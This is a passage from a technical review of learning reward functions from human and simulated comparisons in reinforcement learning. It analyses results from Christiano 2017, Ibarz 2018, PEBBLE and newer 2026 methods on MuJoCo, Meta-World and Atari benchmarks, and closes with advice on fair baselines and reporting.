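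Li and colleagues also trained agents on the negative of the true reward, which in Hopper means rewarding the robot for falling over and moving backwards. Agents trained with the ATAC algorithm on the medium recordings scored 91.5 with the negated reward, 92.3 with random rewards and 94.0 with zero rewards. With the true reward they scored 84.8, or 88.1 when the researchers deleted the falls from the recordings, as they had for the wrong rewards. Copying the recorded behaviour gave a score of 53.3.

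Li and colleagues explain this by the pessimism of offline algorithms, which assign a low value to situations the recordings don't cover because they can't try them out. A fall ends the recording, so whatever follows a fall is uncovered. Under almost any reward, the safest plan is then to behave as the robot did in the longest recordings. In the medium Hopper set, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so an agent that avoids the unknown also hops forwards. They call this a survival instinct and prove that it yields a near-optimal policy if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the behaviour that stays within the data is good by the true reward.

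The reward matters again when the second condition fails. Half-Cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to their quality. On these recordings, CQL scored 57.2 with the true reward and between 42.7 and 43.5 with the three wrong ones. That is a loss of roughly 24% by the formula above, whereas Shin and colleagues found a loss of 2.5% with AWR on the same kind of recordings. The floor evidently depends on the algorithm as well as the data, so it has to be measured for each experiment. Wrong rewards also generally did worse than the true one on Hopper and Walker recordings that mixed several policies, because a policy could stay within the data and perform either well or badly.

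Experimenters can create this problem themselves. Li and colleagues also used recordings of Meta-World robot-arm tasks, which normally all last 500 steps. They ended the successful recordings when the arm reached the goal, and training with wrong rewards then often worked about as well as copying the recorded behavior.

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine part of evaluating any offline algorithm, which is also sensible when testing learning from comparisons. The effect depends on pessimism about missing data, so it does not carry over to agents that collect their own experience, but a constant-reward run is still an easy way to check whether episode endings leak information about the task.

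### What to count

In the 2017 experiments, the baseline and simulated-label curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, but each human-label curve is a single run. Ibarz and colleagues also did three runs per setting, but had only one human-labelled run to examine for each game. With a single run, readers cannot distinguish the effect of human labels from luck. Freire and colleagues found that results from an implementation of the 2017 method varied widely between random seeds even on toy tasks, and they used 15 seeds for their main results.

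The choice of labeller also matters. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Half-Cheetah in 2017, and contractors labelled the rest. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the labelling schedule, and the learning curve became irregular. Runs that use human labels should be repeated with different labellers as well as different seeds, though the expense makes this rare.

To separate final return from learning speed, experimenters usually fix the number of training steps, report the return at the end, and plot the whole learning curve. If the curves are still rising when training stops, the result reflects learning speed, and a claim about final return would require longer runs.

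Percentages are harder to read than they look. The usual normalised score is

(agent − random policy) / (reference − random policy),

but the reference varies. Shin and colleagues use the agent trained on the true reward, Freire and colleagues an optimal policy, and Ibarz and colleagues, in their summary across games, the best result from any of their own settings. A weak reference also inflates the result. On expert recordings of Half-Cheetah, Shin and colleagues report 176.4% for a reward model, but the true-reward agent had scored only 467.8, so 176.4% is a return of about 1,040. The same algorithm scored 4,096.0 on the medium recordings. Raw scores should always accompany the percentages.

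Tuning can favour either side. Christiano and colleagues used settings that already worked with engineered rewards, which favours the baseline, but they also adjusted the entropy bonus, which favours the robot agents trained on comparisons. Trying the same number of settings for each arm seems fairest. But choosing the settings for a learned reward by their engineered return brings back the information that the experiment was supposed to hide, and nobody could do this on a task without a reward formula.

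Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for every reward and set of recordings, including the wrong rewards, and chose the settings with the best true score. This makes their wrong-reward results a generous baseline. They then ran ten new seeds, which kept them from reporting inflated scores from tuning. With random rewards on one set of Hopper recordings, an algorithm called PSPI averaged 101.1 over the two seeds used for tuning but 58.8 over the new ones.

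### Is the baseline's advantage fair?

Ibarz and colleagues consider their own comparison with agents trained on the true reward unfair. They used 6,800 labels, each covering two clips of 25 steps. These labels gave feedback on at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the 50 million the agent played, while the baseline received a reward for every step. The researchers argue that a fair baseline would receive the reward on only 1% of its steps. They say such a baseline would perform very poorly, but they do not report the results.

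The objection is right about information, but its proposed baseline is weak. Someone who has a reward formula can apply it to every step with very little computation, and would never train on only 1% of the rewards. Even someone who had so few could fit a reward model to them instead of leaving the other 99% of steps without a reward. Christiano and colleagues' ablation, which uses the exact total reward for each clip, is a fairer comparison.

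Comparison with an agent trained on the full engineered reward measures how much performance is lost when nobody can write a reward function. A reward model fitted to the exact total reward of the same clips is a better baseline for measuring how much an agent learns from each label. An agent trained on human comparisons may fall short of the fully rewarded agent, and this is less surprising when people label only about 1% of its experience, but it should still be reported as a shortfall.

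Judging agents by the engineered reward also favours that reward because an agent can do exactly what its labellers wanted and still score badly. Christiano and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars, which would earn a poor game score. The same thing can happen unintentionally. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, labellers marked down clips in which the character died, although the score does not penalise death. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent became passive. This is a failure under the engineered reward, but part of it reflects a difference between what the labellers wanted and what the score rewards. A fuller test would also state the goal in words and have people judge the finished agents without knowing which reward trained them.

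### A checklist for claims of a match

When someone claims that comparisons "match" standard reinforcement learning, these questions are worth asking:

- Did the baseline use the same algorithm and the same modified task, or does its score come from another paper?
- Did people provide the labels, or did a program compute them from the engineered reward?
- How well does a constant or random reward do? If the agent learned from fixed recordings and there is no such floor, the claim is close to worthless.
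- Could the agent see the score, or tell when an episode ended?
- How many runs are behind each curve, and how many of them used human labels?
- Does "match" refer to the final return, the speed of learning, or a percentage of some reference score? Is that reference any good?
- Who chose the settings for each arm, and did they look at the engineered return to do it?
- Did the labellers want the same thing that the engineered reward measures?

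## Results on simulated control tasks

On the eight MuJoCo robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed almost as well as one trained on the engineered reward. Later work matched the engineered reward's performance with a different learning algorithm and on harder tasks, but nearly always used simulated labels.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues trained every agent with TRPO on the modified tasks. The baseline agents learned from the true reward, and the others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated comparisons or from 700 human ones. Each curve is based on five runs, except the curve for human labels, which is based on one.

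The human labellers had these instructions:

| Task | What to prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | Movement to the right; if about equal, the higher body |
| Swimmer, Half-Cheetah | The fastest movement to the right |
| Ant | Standing upright; if equal, speed to the right |
| Reacher | The arm's dot close to the target dot throughout the clip |
| Pendulum | The pole pointing roughly up |
| Double pendulum | Both poles pointing up, with the cart near the centre |

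Most of this is the engineered reward put into words. In Reacher, labellers had to rank an arm that was near the target for half the clip and far away for the other half below an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance. A penalty on squared distance gives the same ranking: distances of 0 and 20 centimetres have an average square of 200, while a constant 10 centimetres gives 100. The human runs therefore mostly test whether people can pass on a known goal through comparisons. They say little about whether people would have chosen that goal themselves. (Ant is the exception, because its instructions gave better guidance than the formula did.)

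With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks. Their average return was comparable, but training was less stable and the results varied more. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better on average than agents trained with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

Christiano and colleagues published learning curves but no table of final returns, so they give no percentage for "nearly". The extra variance also matters more in practice than one would think from the averages, because someone who can train only one agent is more likely to get a result far from the average.

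### Is the learned reward better shaped?

The lead at 1,400 labels is surprising, since the simulated labeller has no information beyond the formula. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be slightly better shaped, because the reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour usually followed by high reward.

For example, a hopping robot crouches before it jumps, but a formula based on forward speed gives almost no reward for the crouch. Crouches and jumps tend to appear in the same clips, so when those clips are preferred, the learned reward could increase for both. The policy would then receive reward for the crouch immediately instead of only after the jump. This mechanism can only move credit between steps in the same clip, so it reaches back at most 1.5 seconds.

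The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it in 2017, and there are at least two others. One is that the agents with learned rewards may have explored more. Christiano and colleagues mention their entropy bonus for the robot tasks only in connection with agents that learned from the reward model. If the baseline ran without it, the extra exploration alone could have raised those agents' returns. Another is chance, since the lead was small and each curve was based on five runs.

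A later experiment is evidence against shaping as a dependable benefit. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO on other robot tasks and listed an entropy bonus of zero among their PPO settings. Agents with the learned reward did worse than agents with the engineered one, even with 2,100 labels. Because the tasks, algorithm and code all differed from 2017, this doesn't refute the shaping explanation for the original result, but it fits the exploration explanation rather well.

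Two more experiments would help separate the explanations. One would give the baseline the same entropy bonus. The other would freeze the final reward model, train new agents on it from scratch, and compare them with agents trained on the engineered reward under identical settings. If the agents trained on the frozen model still did better, the learned reward would be better shaped. Until someone runs these experiments, it seems safest to treat the 1,400-label result as matching the engineered reward.

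### PEBBLE: the second round

The 2017 method needed many environment steps because TRPO is on-policy, and many of its early labels went to clips of a robot twitching on the floor. Lee and colleagues made three changes to the method.

**Exploration before any labels.** For the first 10,000 steps the agent ignores the task and tries to reach unfamiliar states. Its reward for a state s is

r = ln ‖s − sₖ‖,

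where sₖ is the k-th nearest state among all those it has stored and ‖ ‖ means distance. If that neighbour is 0.5 away, the reward is −0.69; if it is 5 away, the reward is 1.61. (The program then divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation.) The point is to give the labeller something to judge. Two clips of random twitching look much alike, and choosing between them teaches the reward model very little, whereas a clip of a robot rolling over and one of it lunging forwards are easy to rank.

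**An off-policy learner.** The agent learns with SAC, which reuses old steps and so needs less fresh play than TRPO or PPO.

PEBBLE reuses old steps, but their rewards come from older versions of the reward model. For example, an early reward model might give +0.8 for toppling forwards, then −0.3 after training on more labels. Without a correction, SAC would learn from both numbers for the same behaviour. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done on Atari.

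Labels arrive in sessions, one every 20,000 steps. On Cheetah and Walker, a budget of 1,400 comparisons means ten sessions of 140, so labelling ends after roughly 200,000 steps and the agent continues with a fixed reward model. Lee and colleagues mostly asked about pairs whose predicted preference probability was closest to one half. This rule and the older disagreement rule both beat random pairs on the four-legged Quadruped, but neither made a difference on Walker or Cheetah.

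They averaged ten runs per setting and compared each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward:

| Method | Tasks | Simulated comparisons | Against the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE (SAC) | Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped | 1,400 | Level with SAC |
| 2017 method rebuilt on PPO | Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped | Up to 2,100 | Below PPO |
| PEBBLE (SAC) | Meta-World: Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | Budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 | Level with SAC |
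| PEBBLE (SAC) | Meta-World: Sweep Into, Drawer Open | Budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 | Level with SAC |

The measure is return on the three locomotion tasks, which come from the DeepMind Control Suite, and success rate on the Meta-World tasks.

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Relabelling alone made a large difference, and adding exploration before the first labels then improved both learning speed and final performance. The exploration phase also helped the PPO version on Quadruped and Walker, which suggests that the older method struggled partly because its first clips were poor. The baselines were ordinary SAC and PPO, and Lee and colleagues describe the exploration phase only for agents that learn from comparisons. A stricter test would also give the true-reward agents this phase, although it lasts only 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes.

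PEBBLE matches SAC with 1,400 labels on three locomotion tasks, but sweeping an object into a hole or opening a drawer took around 18 to 36 times as many, up to 50,000 (see the last two rows of the table). At four seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 56 hours.

Every result in the table comes from simulated labels, and a simulated labeller can distinguish two gaits that differ very slightly. The results show that comparisons carry enough information to replace the engineered reward when the labels are perfect. They don't measure how much human labels lower scores, and that drop can vary between datasets. In offline tests in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human labels lowered the average score only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the score on one set of Walker recordings fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

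### A top score on one leg

Lee and colleagues also labelled some comparisons themselves, and one of these experiments revealed a fault in the benchmark. When they trained Walker on the engineered reward, it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. They then trained it with 200 human comparisons, and it walked more naturally, using both legs.

The return does not measure this improvement. The one-legged robot already has the top score, so the two-legged one can at best match it, and a learning curve would show a tie or a slight loss. Simulated labels would not have helped either, because a program that ranks clips by the same formula would not mark down a one-legged gait that the formula scores perfectly.

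This is a demonstration rather than a measurement, because the labellers were the researchers, who knew which fault they wanted to remove and judged the outcome by eye. An engineer could also have added a term to the reward formula, but only after noticing the limp, and a person who compares clips is already watching the robot.

People can also ask for odd gaits on purpose. Christiano and colleagues taught Half-Cheetah to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, in under an hour. They needed 900 to teach Hopper to backflip, while Lee and colleagues needed 50 with PEBBLE. Both teams judged their backflips by eye and may have had different standards, so the 18-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide to how many comparisons PEBBLE saves.

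A newer experiment in *LEMUR* (2026) shows that two people's preferences can lead the same simulated robot to move very differently. Two of the researchers each gave 200 comparisons on a running cheetah in under 30 minutes. One preferred speed, and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement. The agent trained on the first researcher's comparisons took long, bounding strides, while the other moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. The second agent would count as a failure under a reward for forward speed, even though it moved the way its teacher wanted.

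### Newer methods, up to 2026

The basic experiment has changed little since 2021. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still takes its SAC set-up from PEBBLE and computes its labels from the environment's reward. Some studies now use more labels than a person could supply. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) fits reward models for MuJoCo tasks to 100,000 comparisons drawn from only 500 recorded trajectories.

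Two methods from 2026 change more of the design. Neither is reported with a true-reward baseline, so how close they get to the engineered reward is unknown.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let the agent plan. Besides the reward model, it learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and an estimate of long-run value. Before each move it imagines several hundred short sequences of actions, 7 or 11 steps long, and scores each by

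Σ γᵗ(r + λᵣuᵣ + λ_d u_d) + γᴴ(q + λ_q u_q),

where the sum runs over the H planned steps. Here r is the predicted reward, q is the estimated value of everything after the plan ends, and the three u terms measure how uncertain the agent is about the reward, the world's response and the value. The λ weights set how much uncertainty counts. Because uncertainty raises the score, the agent seeks out situations it doesn't yet understand, and those make informative clips. When the label budget runs out, planning stops and an ordinary learned policy takes over.

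Nabail and colleagues tested this on ten Meta-World tasks with simulated labels, one million steps of play and 10 to 15 runs per task. The rivals in the last column are RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, two methods that learn from comparisons without planning:

| Task | Maximum comparisons | UBP2, % success | Better of two rivals, % success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 97.8 | 94.2 |
| Window Close | 500 | 93.1 | 85.2 |
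| Handle Press | 1,000 | 93.4 | 84.5 |
| Coffee Button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 90.4 |
| Faucet Open | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 70.7 | 48.2 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 85.8 | 65.6 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 77.7 | 38.1 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 29.9 | 7.5 |

These percentages are averages over the whole of training, not final success rates. An agent that fails for the first half million steps and succeeds every time after that would score about 50. A low figure can therefore mean slow learning, failure or both, and an agent with the true reward would also fall short of 100. The table shows that UBP2 learned sooner than the other methods on nine of the ten tasks. Without the uncertainty terms and its own rule for choosing questions, its average over the ten tasks fell from 76.1 to 62.6, and its score on Sweep Into fell from 36.4 to 1.1.

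On Sweep Into and Drawer Open, UBP2 used a fifth or less of the labels in PEBBLE's budgets. PEBBLE's runs matched SAC on those tasks, but nobody has shown that UBP2's do, so the two label counts aren't known to give the same performance.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) removed the reward model. Their program shows each pair of clips to 50 simulated labellers, who answer with some randomness, and converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return. If 36 of the 50 prefer clip 1, the share is 0.72 and the estimated difference is ln(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.94 in favour of clip 1. The policy learns directly from these differences, with a limit on each update like the one in PPO.

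Their analysis gives a reason to avoid both very short and very long clips. With high probability, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν,

where L is the clip length, N is the number of steps that the labellers watch per update, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ν is the labellers' largest error in guessing what happens after the clip. Longer clips mean fewer clips for the same N, which raises the first term. They also push the guess further into the future, where it counts for less, and that lowers the second. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the first term by 3.2 and cuts the second by 36%. On Half-Cheetah, the best clip length did grow as Assmus and colleagues allowed more viewing.

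Assmus and colleagues ran SP3O on Ant, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer, with 100 runs per setting. At the longest episodes, it beat three other methods that work without a reward model on all three tasks, given the right clip length. Each of the 100 updates uses as many steps as 45 pairs of full episodes, which is 90,000 steps when episodes last 1,000 steps. Cut into 50-step clips, those steps make 900 pairs, and with 50 answers per pair the whole run needs 4.5 million answers, more than 3,000 times PEBBLE's 1,400. With 5-step clips it needs 45 million. The simulated labellers also knew how each episode continued after the clip, which a person would have to guess. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get. For anyone who plans to use human labellers, the number of answers required is a good reason to keep the reward model, which learns from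 a few hundred human answers and predicts millions more.

*MAPL* (2026) trained simulated robots to walk over several terrains at a commanded speed. It compared its learned rewards with a baseline, PPO trained on a reward that experts had carefully tuned, which the researchers expected to be the upper limit. Each reward model learned from 500 pairs of trajectories, compared by the language model GPT-5-mini. Over five runs per method, the learned rewards matched the expert reward's final performance on every terrain and exceeded it on some. A rival method's learned rewards, used alone, did not produce a usable gait. Learned rewards can therefore match a strong engineered reward with 500 comparisons, at least when performance is measured by how closely the robot keeps to its commanded speed, but this depends on how the reward model is built.

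### Why these tasks suit comparisons

Locomotion rewards are dense and smooth. The robot receives reward at every step, and slightly better movement receives slightly more, so the totals of almost any two clips differ. For example, two 1.5-second clips of Half-Cheetah, each 30 steps long, total 60 and 66 at average speeds of 2.0 and 2.2 metres per second, so a simulated labeller can pick the faster one. In Pong, two clips in which nobody scores have the same total, so the labeller cannot rank them.

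The reward is also easy to learn. On Half-Cheetah it depends on little more than forward speed, the reward model's 17 inputs include velocities, and 700 comparisons amount to about 40 per input. Errors do limited damage too. If the model overrates a gait by a few per cent, the resulting policy will probably still run, but slightly slower.

Timing also helps, because a stride fits inside a clip and the labeller sees the action and its result together. Even a robot that has barely learned to move gets further right in some clips than in others, so the first labels already favour progress towards the goal.

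People benefit less from this than programs do, because a difference of 0.2 metres per second is hard to see. Even for the pendulum, the simplest task, the instructions warned contractors to expect many ties, where the pole had already fallen in both clips, and many clips in which the pole had left the screen.

### Where a gap remains

The gaps appear where these conditions hold less well. In the manipulation tasks, clips of an arm that has not yet touched the drawer don't show how to pull it. This probably explains much of the increase in PEBBLE's label budgets from 1,400 to tens of thousands, and Hammer and Sweep Into are still slow to learn in 2026. The choice of algorithm can cause a gap even on locomotion tasks, as it did with the PPO version of the 2017 method on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped.

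Even when the true reward is smooth, the reward model still needs some comparisons from later in training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agents that maximised it could behave bizarrely.

Reward models are harder to learn from images because they have to infer speed and posture from pixels. Nabail and colleagues repeated two Control Suite tasks with camera images in place of joint positions and velocities. UBP2 still outperformed the methods without planning on Walker, but it did worse than them on Cheetah. PEBBLE had matched the true reward on Cheetah when it was given the robot's state directly.

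## Results on Atari, game by game

Results vary far more across Atari games than across robot tasks. The two main experiments, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, together cover ten games, six of which appear in both. Their results clearly agree on only two of those six, with comparisons being enough for Pong but not for Breakout. In the other four, whether comparisons are enough depends on the learning algorithm and the baseline.

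### Seven games with A2C

Christiano and colleagues trained A2C agents on seven games. Some agents learned from 5,500 human comparisons per game, others learned from simulated labels, and the baseline agents learned from the game score.

The 2017 paper gives the wrong numbers of simulated labels for Atari. It lists 350, 700 and 1,400, which are the counts from the robot tasks, but a few lines later describes results with 3,300. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2017 paper, list 3,300 and 5,500 when they compare their scores with the earlier ones. The 2017 scores below are the rounded figures from that comparison.

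In Pong and in BeamRider, where the player shoots enemy ships, agents with only 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to the baseline. Agents with 3,300 labels and agents with 5,500 both scored about 10,000 in BeamRider and 20 in Pong, a win of about 21 points to 1. However, when all the Pong labels came at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

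Agents learned more slowly than the baseline in Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and collects divers, and in Q\*bert, where a character hops between blocks to change their colour. They eventually came close to the baseline in both games. Increasing the number of labels from 3,300 to 5,500 raised the Q\*bert score from about 5,000 to 13,000 and the Seaquest score from 800 to 1,200.

Longer training might have changed these two results. Christiano and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to fall steadily to zero at 80 million steps, but they stopped at 50 million. At that point it was still three eighths of its initial value, so the agents could have gone on improving. (The baseline could have as well.)

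In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated labels never matched the baseline, but they did learn to play. They often cleared the first level of Space Invaders, and they reached about 20 points in Breakout, "or 50 with enough labels". Christiano and colleagues don't say how many labels are enough, but it was probably more than 5,500, since 3,300 and 5,500 labels both gave about 20 points.

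Enduro is harder to classify. Agents trained with simulated labels scored about zero, but the baseline also learned little. The two are technically tied, but because both passed hardly any cars, the tie is not evidence that the reward model works.

In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated labels. The exceptions were Enduro, where the agent trained on human labels beat the baseline, and Q\*bert, where it never got past the first level. Each of these results comes from a single run.

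### The same test with a different learner

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with an improved version of DQN, which replays a stored step more often if the agent's prediction for it was far off. They tested nine games. They dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are very hard to explore without help.

Every agent played for 50 million steps, with three runs per setting. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected before the main training began. Three smaller schedules had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels in every part, for totals of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most of the labels came from a simulated labeller.

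Some of the agents had no demonstrations, which makes them the closest match to the 2017 agents. These are their scores with simulated labels:

| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
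| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

The results look about the same with A2C and DQN only in Pong and Seaquest. The A2C results suggest that comparisons work well in BeamRider and are useless in Enduro, while the DQN results suggest nearly the opposite. At the larger label counts, DQN scored five times as much as A2C in Breakout, and A2C scored more than three times as much as DQN in BeamRider.

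A2C was most likely the obstacle on Enduro in 2017, because DQN later reached 1,400 with a reward model of nearly the same design and fewer labels than the A2C agents that scored nothing. A weak agent can also limit what the reward model learns. If it seldom passes a car, the labeller has few clips of overtaking to choose.

In Q\*bert, the better learner depended on the label budget. DQN led 7,800 to 5,000 with roughly 3,300 labels, but A2C led 13,000 to 5,800 at the larger counts.

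DQN also scored lower in BeamRider and Q\*bert with twice as many labels. The simulated labeller makes no mistakes, so labelling errors didn't cause the drops. They may be chance, since each setting had only three runs, and Ibarz and colleagues don't explain them. Differences of 20 or 30 per cent in these scores probably don't mean much, but differences of three to five times are harder to dismiss.

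Besides changing the learner, Ibarz and colleagues used one reward model instead of three, chose pairs of clips at random, and kept every label instead of only the latest 3,000. They attribute the difference in scores between the two experiments to the learner, which is plausible given what happened in Enduro, but they did not check this by running A2C in their own system.

These scores also don't show which learner came closer to its own baseline, because Ibarz and colleagues give no result for the same DQN agent trained on the game score without demonstrations. The fivefold improvement in Breakout is progress, but an agent that learned from the game score and demonstrations reached 310, more than three times the 100 that DQN reached with comparisons.

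### Against the same agent on the true reward

For comparison with the engineered reward, Ibarz and colleagues give scores for deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which adds recordings of an expert game tester to DQN. The agent first trains on the recordings alone, then keeps them permanently in its replay buffer. An extra term in its loss trains it to value the tester's action above the alternatives.

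The agents with a learned reward had the full 6,800 simulated labels. They also had 1,000 automatic labels, for which a program paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and always preferred the demonstration. The results therefore show what comparisons and demonstrations achieve together, without human error in the comparisons:

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Learned / true | Tester's average |
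|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 | Ahead by 8 points | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% | 72,415 |
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% | 16,204 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% | 33,220 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% | 89,210 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% | 71,023 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% | 38 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% | 74,374 |

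The learned reward is ahead in two games and behind in seven. The median game is Q\*bert, at 64%.

These percentages are raw ratios. Unlike normalised scores, they don't subtract what an agent would earn by playing at random, which makes an agent that is behind look better. The difference is small when random play earns little. If random play earned 400 points in BeamRider, for example, the normalised score would be 3,700 / 4,770, or 78% instead of 79%. The difference matters more when the agent's own score is low. If random play earned 300 points in Seaquest, the normalised score would be 200 / 12,100, or less than 2%.

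The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, so the ratio of the raw scores, 19 to 11 (173%), is meaningless. Measured from −21, the two agents have 40 and 32 points, a ratio of 125%.

### How good is the baseline?

The true-reward scores may come from a different experiment than the others. Ibarz and colleagues cite the original DQfD publication for the true-reward agent and describe no true-reward runs of their own, so they probably took the scores from that publication. If so, the true-reward agents may have seen the game endings that the experimenters hid from the others. In Seaquest, hiding the endings kept the score low in every version of the 2018 experiment, so the 4% is not a reliable measure of how much learning from comparisons lowers the score.

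The baseline scored lower than the tester in BeamRider, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest, even though it had both the true reward and the demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge it reached only 14% of the tester's average, so an agent with 65% of the baseline's score still plays very poorly.

The lead on Pong reflects a weak baseline more than the quality of the learned reward. The agent trained on the true reward scored only 11, while the 2017 agents reached 20 from simulated comparisons, about level with their own baseline. Comparisons are enough to play Pong nearly perfectly, but whether they beat the engineered reward depends on how well the agent trained on that reward was set up.

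In Private Eye, most of the agents' success came from the demonstrations. Agents that had only comparisons made no progress. When agents had demonstrations but no automatic labels, adding comparisons seriously hurt their performance, and they did worse than agents that only copied the tester. Reaching the score of 52,000 took demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels together, and it was still well below the tester's 72,415.

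Demonstrations can also make an agent worse. In Enduro, the tester drove poorly, and agents trained without demonstrations scored 1,600 (83% of the true-reward score), compared with 1,200 (62%) for agents trained with them. The true-reward agent had the demonstrations too, so the comparison isn't like-for-like, but it suggests that the learned reward itself accounts for less of the Enduro gap than it appears to in the table.

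Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, meaning that the agents beat this particular tester, who lost to Pong's built-in opponent by eight points on average. By the same standard, Breakout should arguably count as well, since the agent's average of 85 is above the tester's best game of 79. That average is still far below the 310 that the same algorithm scored with the true reward.

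### How scores change with the number of labels

If an agent is behind because it has too few labels, its score should rise as the budget grows. Across the four schedules, from 1,133 labels to 6,800, Ibarz and colleagues found this in some games only:

| Game | Effect of more simulated labels |
|---|---|
| Pong | None needed: the smallest schedule was enough |
| Enduro | Higher scores, but only without demonstrations |
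| BeamRider | Higher scores with demonstrations; without them, a peak at a low number and then a decline |
| Q\*bert, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Higher scores if the agent had demonstrations |
| Breakout, Seaquest | No clear trend |

Without demonstrations, extra labels did not improve performance on Hero, and agents made no real progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. When an agent never scores, the labeller has no basis for choosing between examples of its behaviour, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

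Breakout and Seaquest have two of the largest gaps in the 2018 results, and six times as many labels did not reliably narrow either of them. In Breakout, the score depends heavily on whether the agent discovers that it can send the ball through a hole in the wall, so that it bounces around behind the bricks. Only some runs find this trick, and the 27% for Breakout is an average of three runs, so it could easily have been higher or lower with other random seeds.

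Trying two smaller label budgets first can show whether a large one is worth paying for. If doubling the labels makes no difference in a game like Seaquest, something other than the number of labels is limiting performance.

### Sorting the games

The table below groups the games by their results in the two experiments. The 2018 column has no "slower" group because that experiment's comparison with the true reward gives only final scores.

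| Result | 2017: A2C, no demonstrations | 2018: DQfD, simulated labels and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the baseline | Enduro (human labels only) | Pong, Private Eye |
| Matched or close | BeamRider, Pong | None |
| Near the baseline in the end, but slower | Seaquest, Q\*bert | – |
| Did not match | Breakout, Space Invaders | BeamRider, Montezuma's Revenge, Q\*bert, Enduro, Hero, Breakout, Seaquest |
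| Neither agent learned much | Enduro (simulated labels) | None |

The Pong result is the most reliable. Agents trained with comparisons scored 19 or 20 with both learners at every budget for which Ibarz and colleagues list scores, and an agent trained with Rahtz's independent code, *learning from human preferences*, also learned the game. Pong is also the easiest of these games to get right, so it tests whether the code works more than it tests the method.

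On Seaquest, an agent with a learned reward scored 1,200 in 2017, close to its baseline, while another scored 500 in 2018, only 4% of its baseline. Most of this change comes from the baseline, because the difference between the two agents' scores is small compared with the 12,400 that DQfD scored as the 2018 baseline. If 1,200 was close to what A2C got from the true reward in 2017, then A2C earned only a small fraction of what DQfD did.

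The BeamRider results show the opposite pattern. The 2018 agent reached only 79% of its baseline, but the 2017 agent, with fewer labels and no demonstrations, scored 10,000, nearly twice what DQfD earned from the true reward. In this game, the choice of learner affected the score more than whether the reward was learned or true.

Breakout is the only game in which the learned reward clearly did worse than the baseline in both experiments, with no sign that the baseline was unusual. Space Invaders may show the same pattern, but only the 2017 experiment included it.

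### A newer yardstick

A2C and DQN are old algorithms, and ten games are a small part of the usual benchmark. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) uses results for eight players, including a random policy and a human expert, on all 57 classic Atari games. The results come from the paper on Agent57, a later Atari agent. The researchers looked for the overall ranking of the eight players that disagrees least with the rankings in the individual games.

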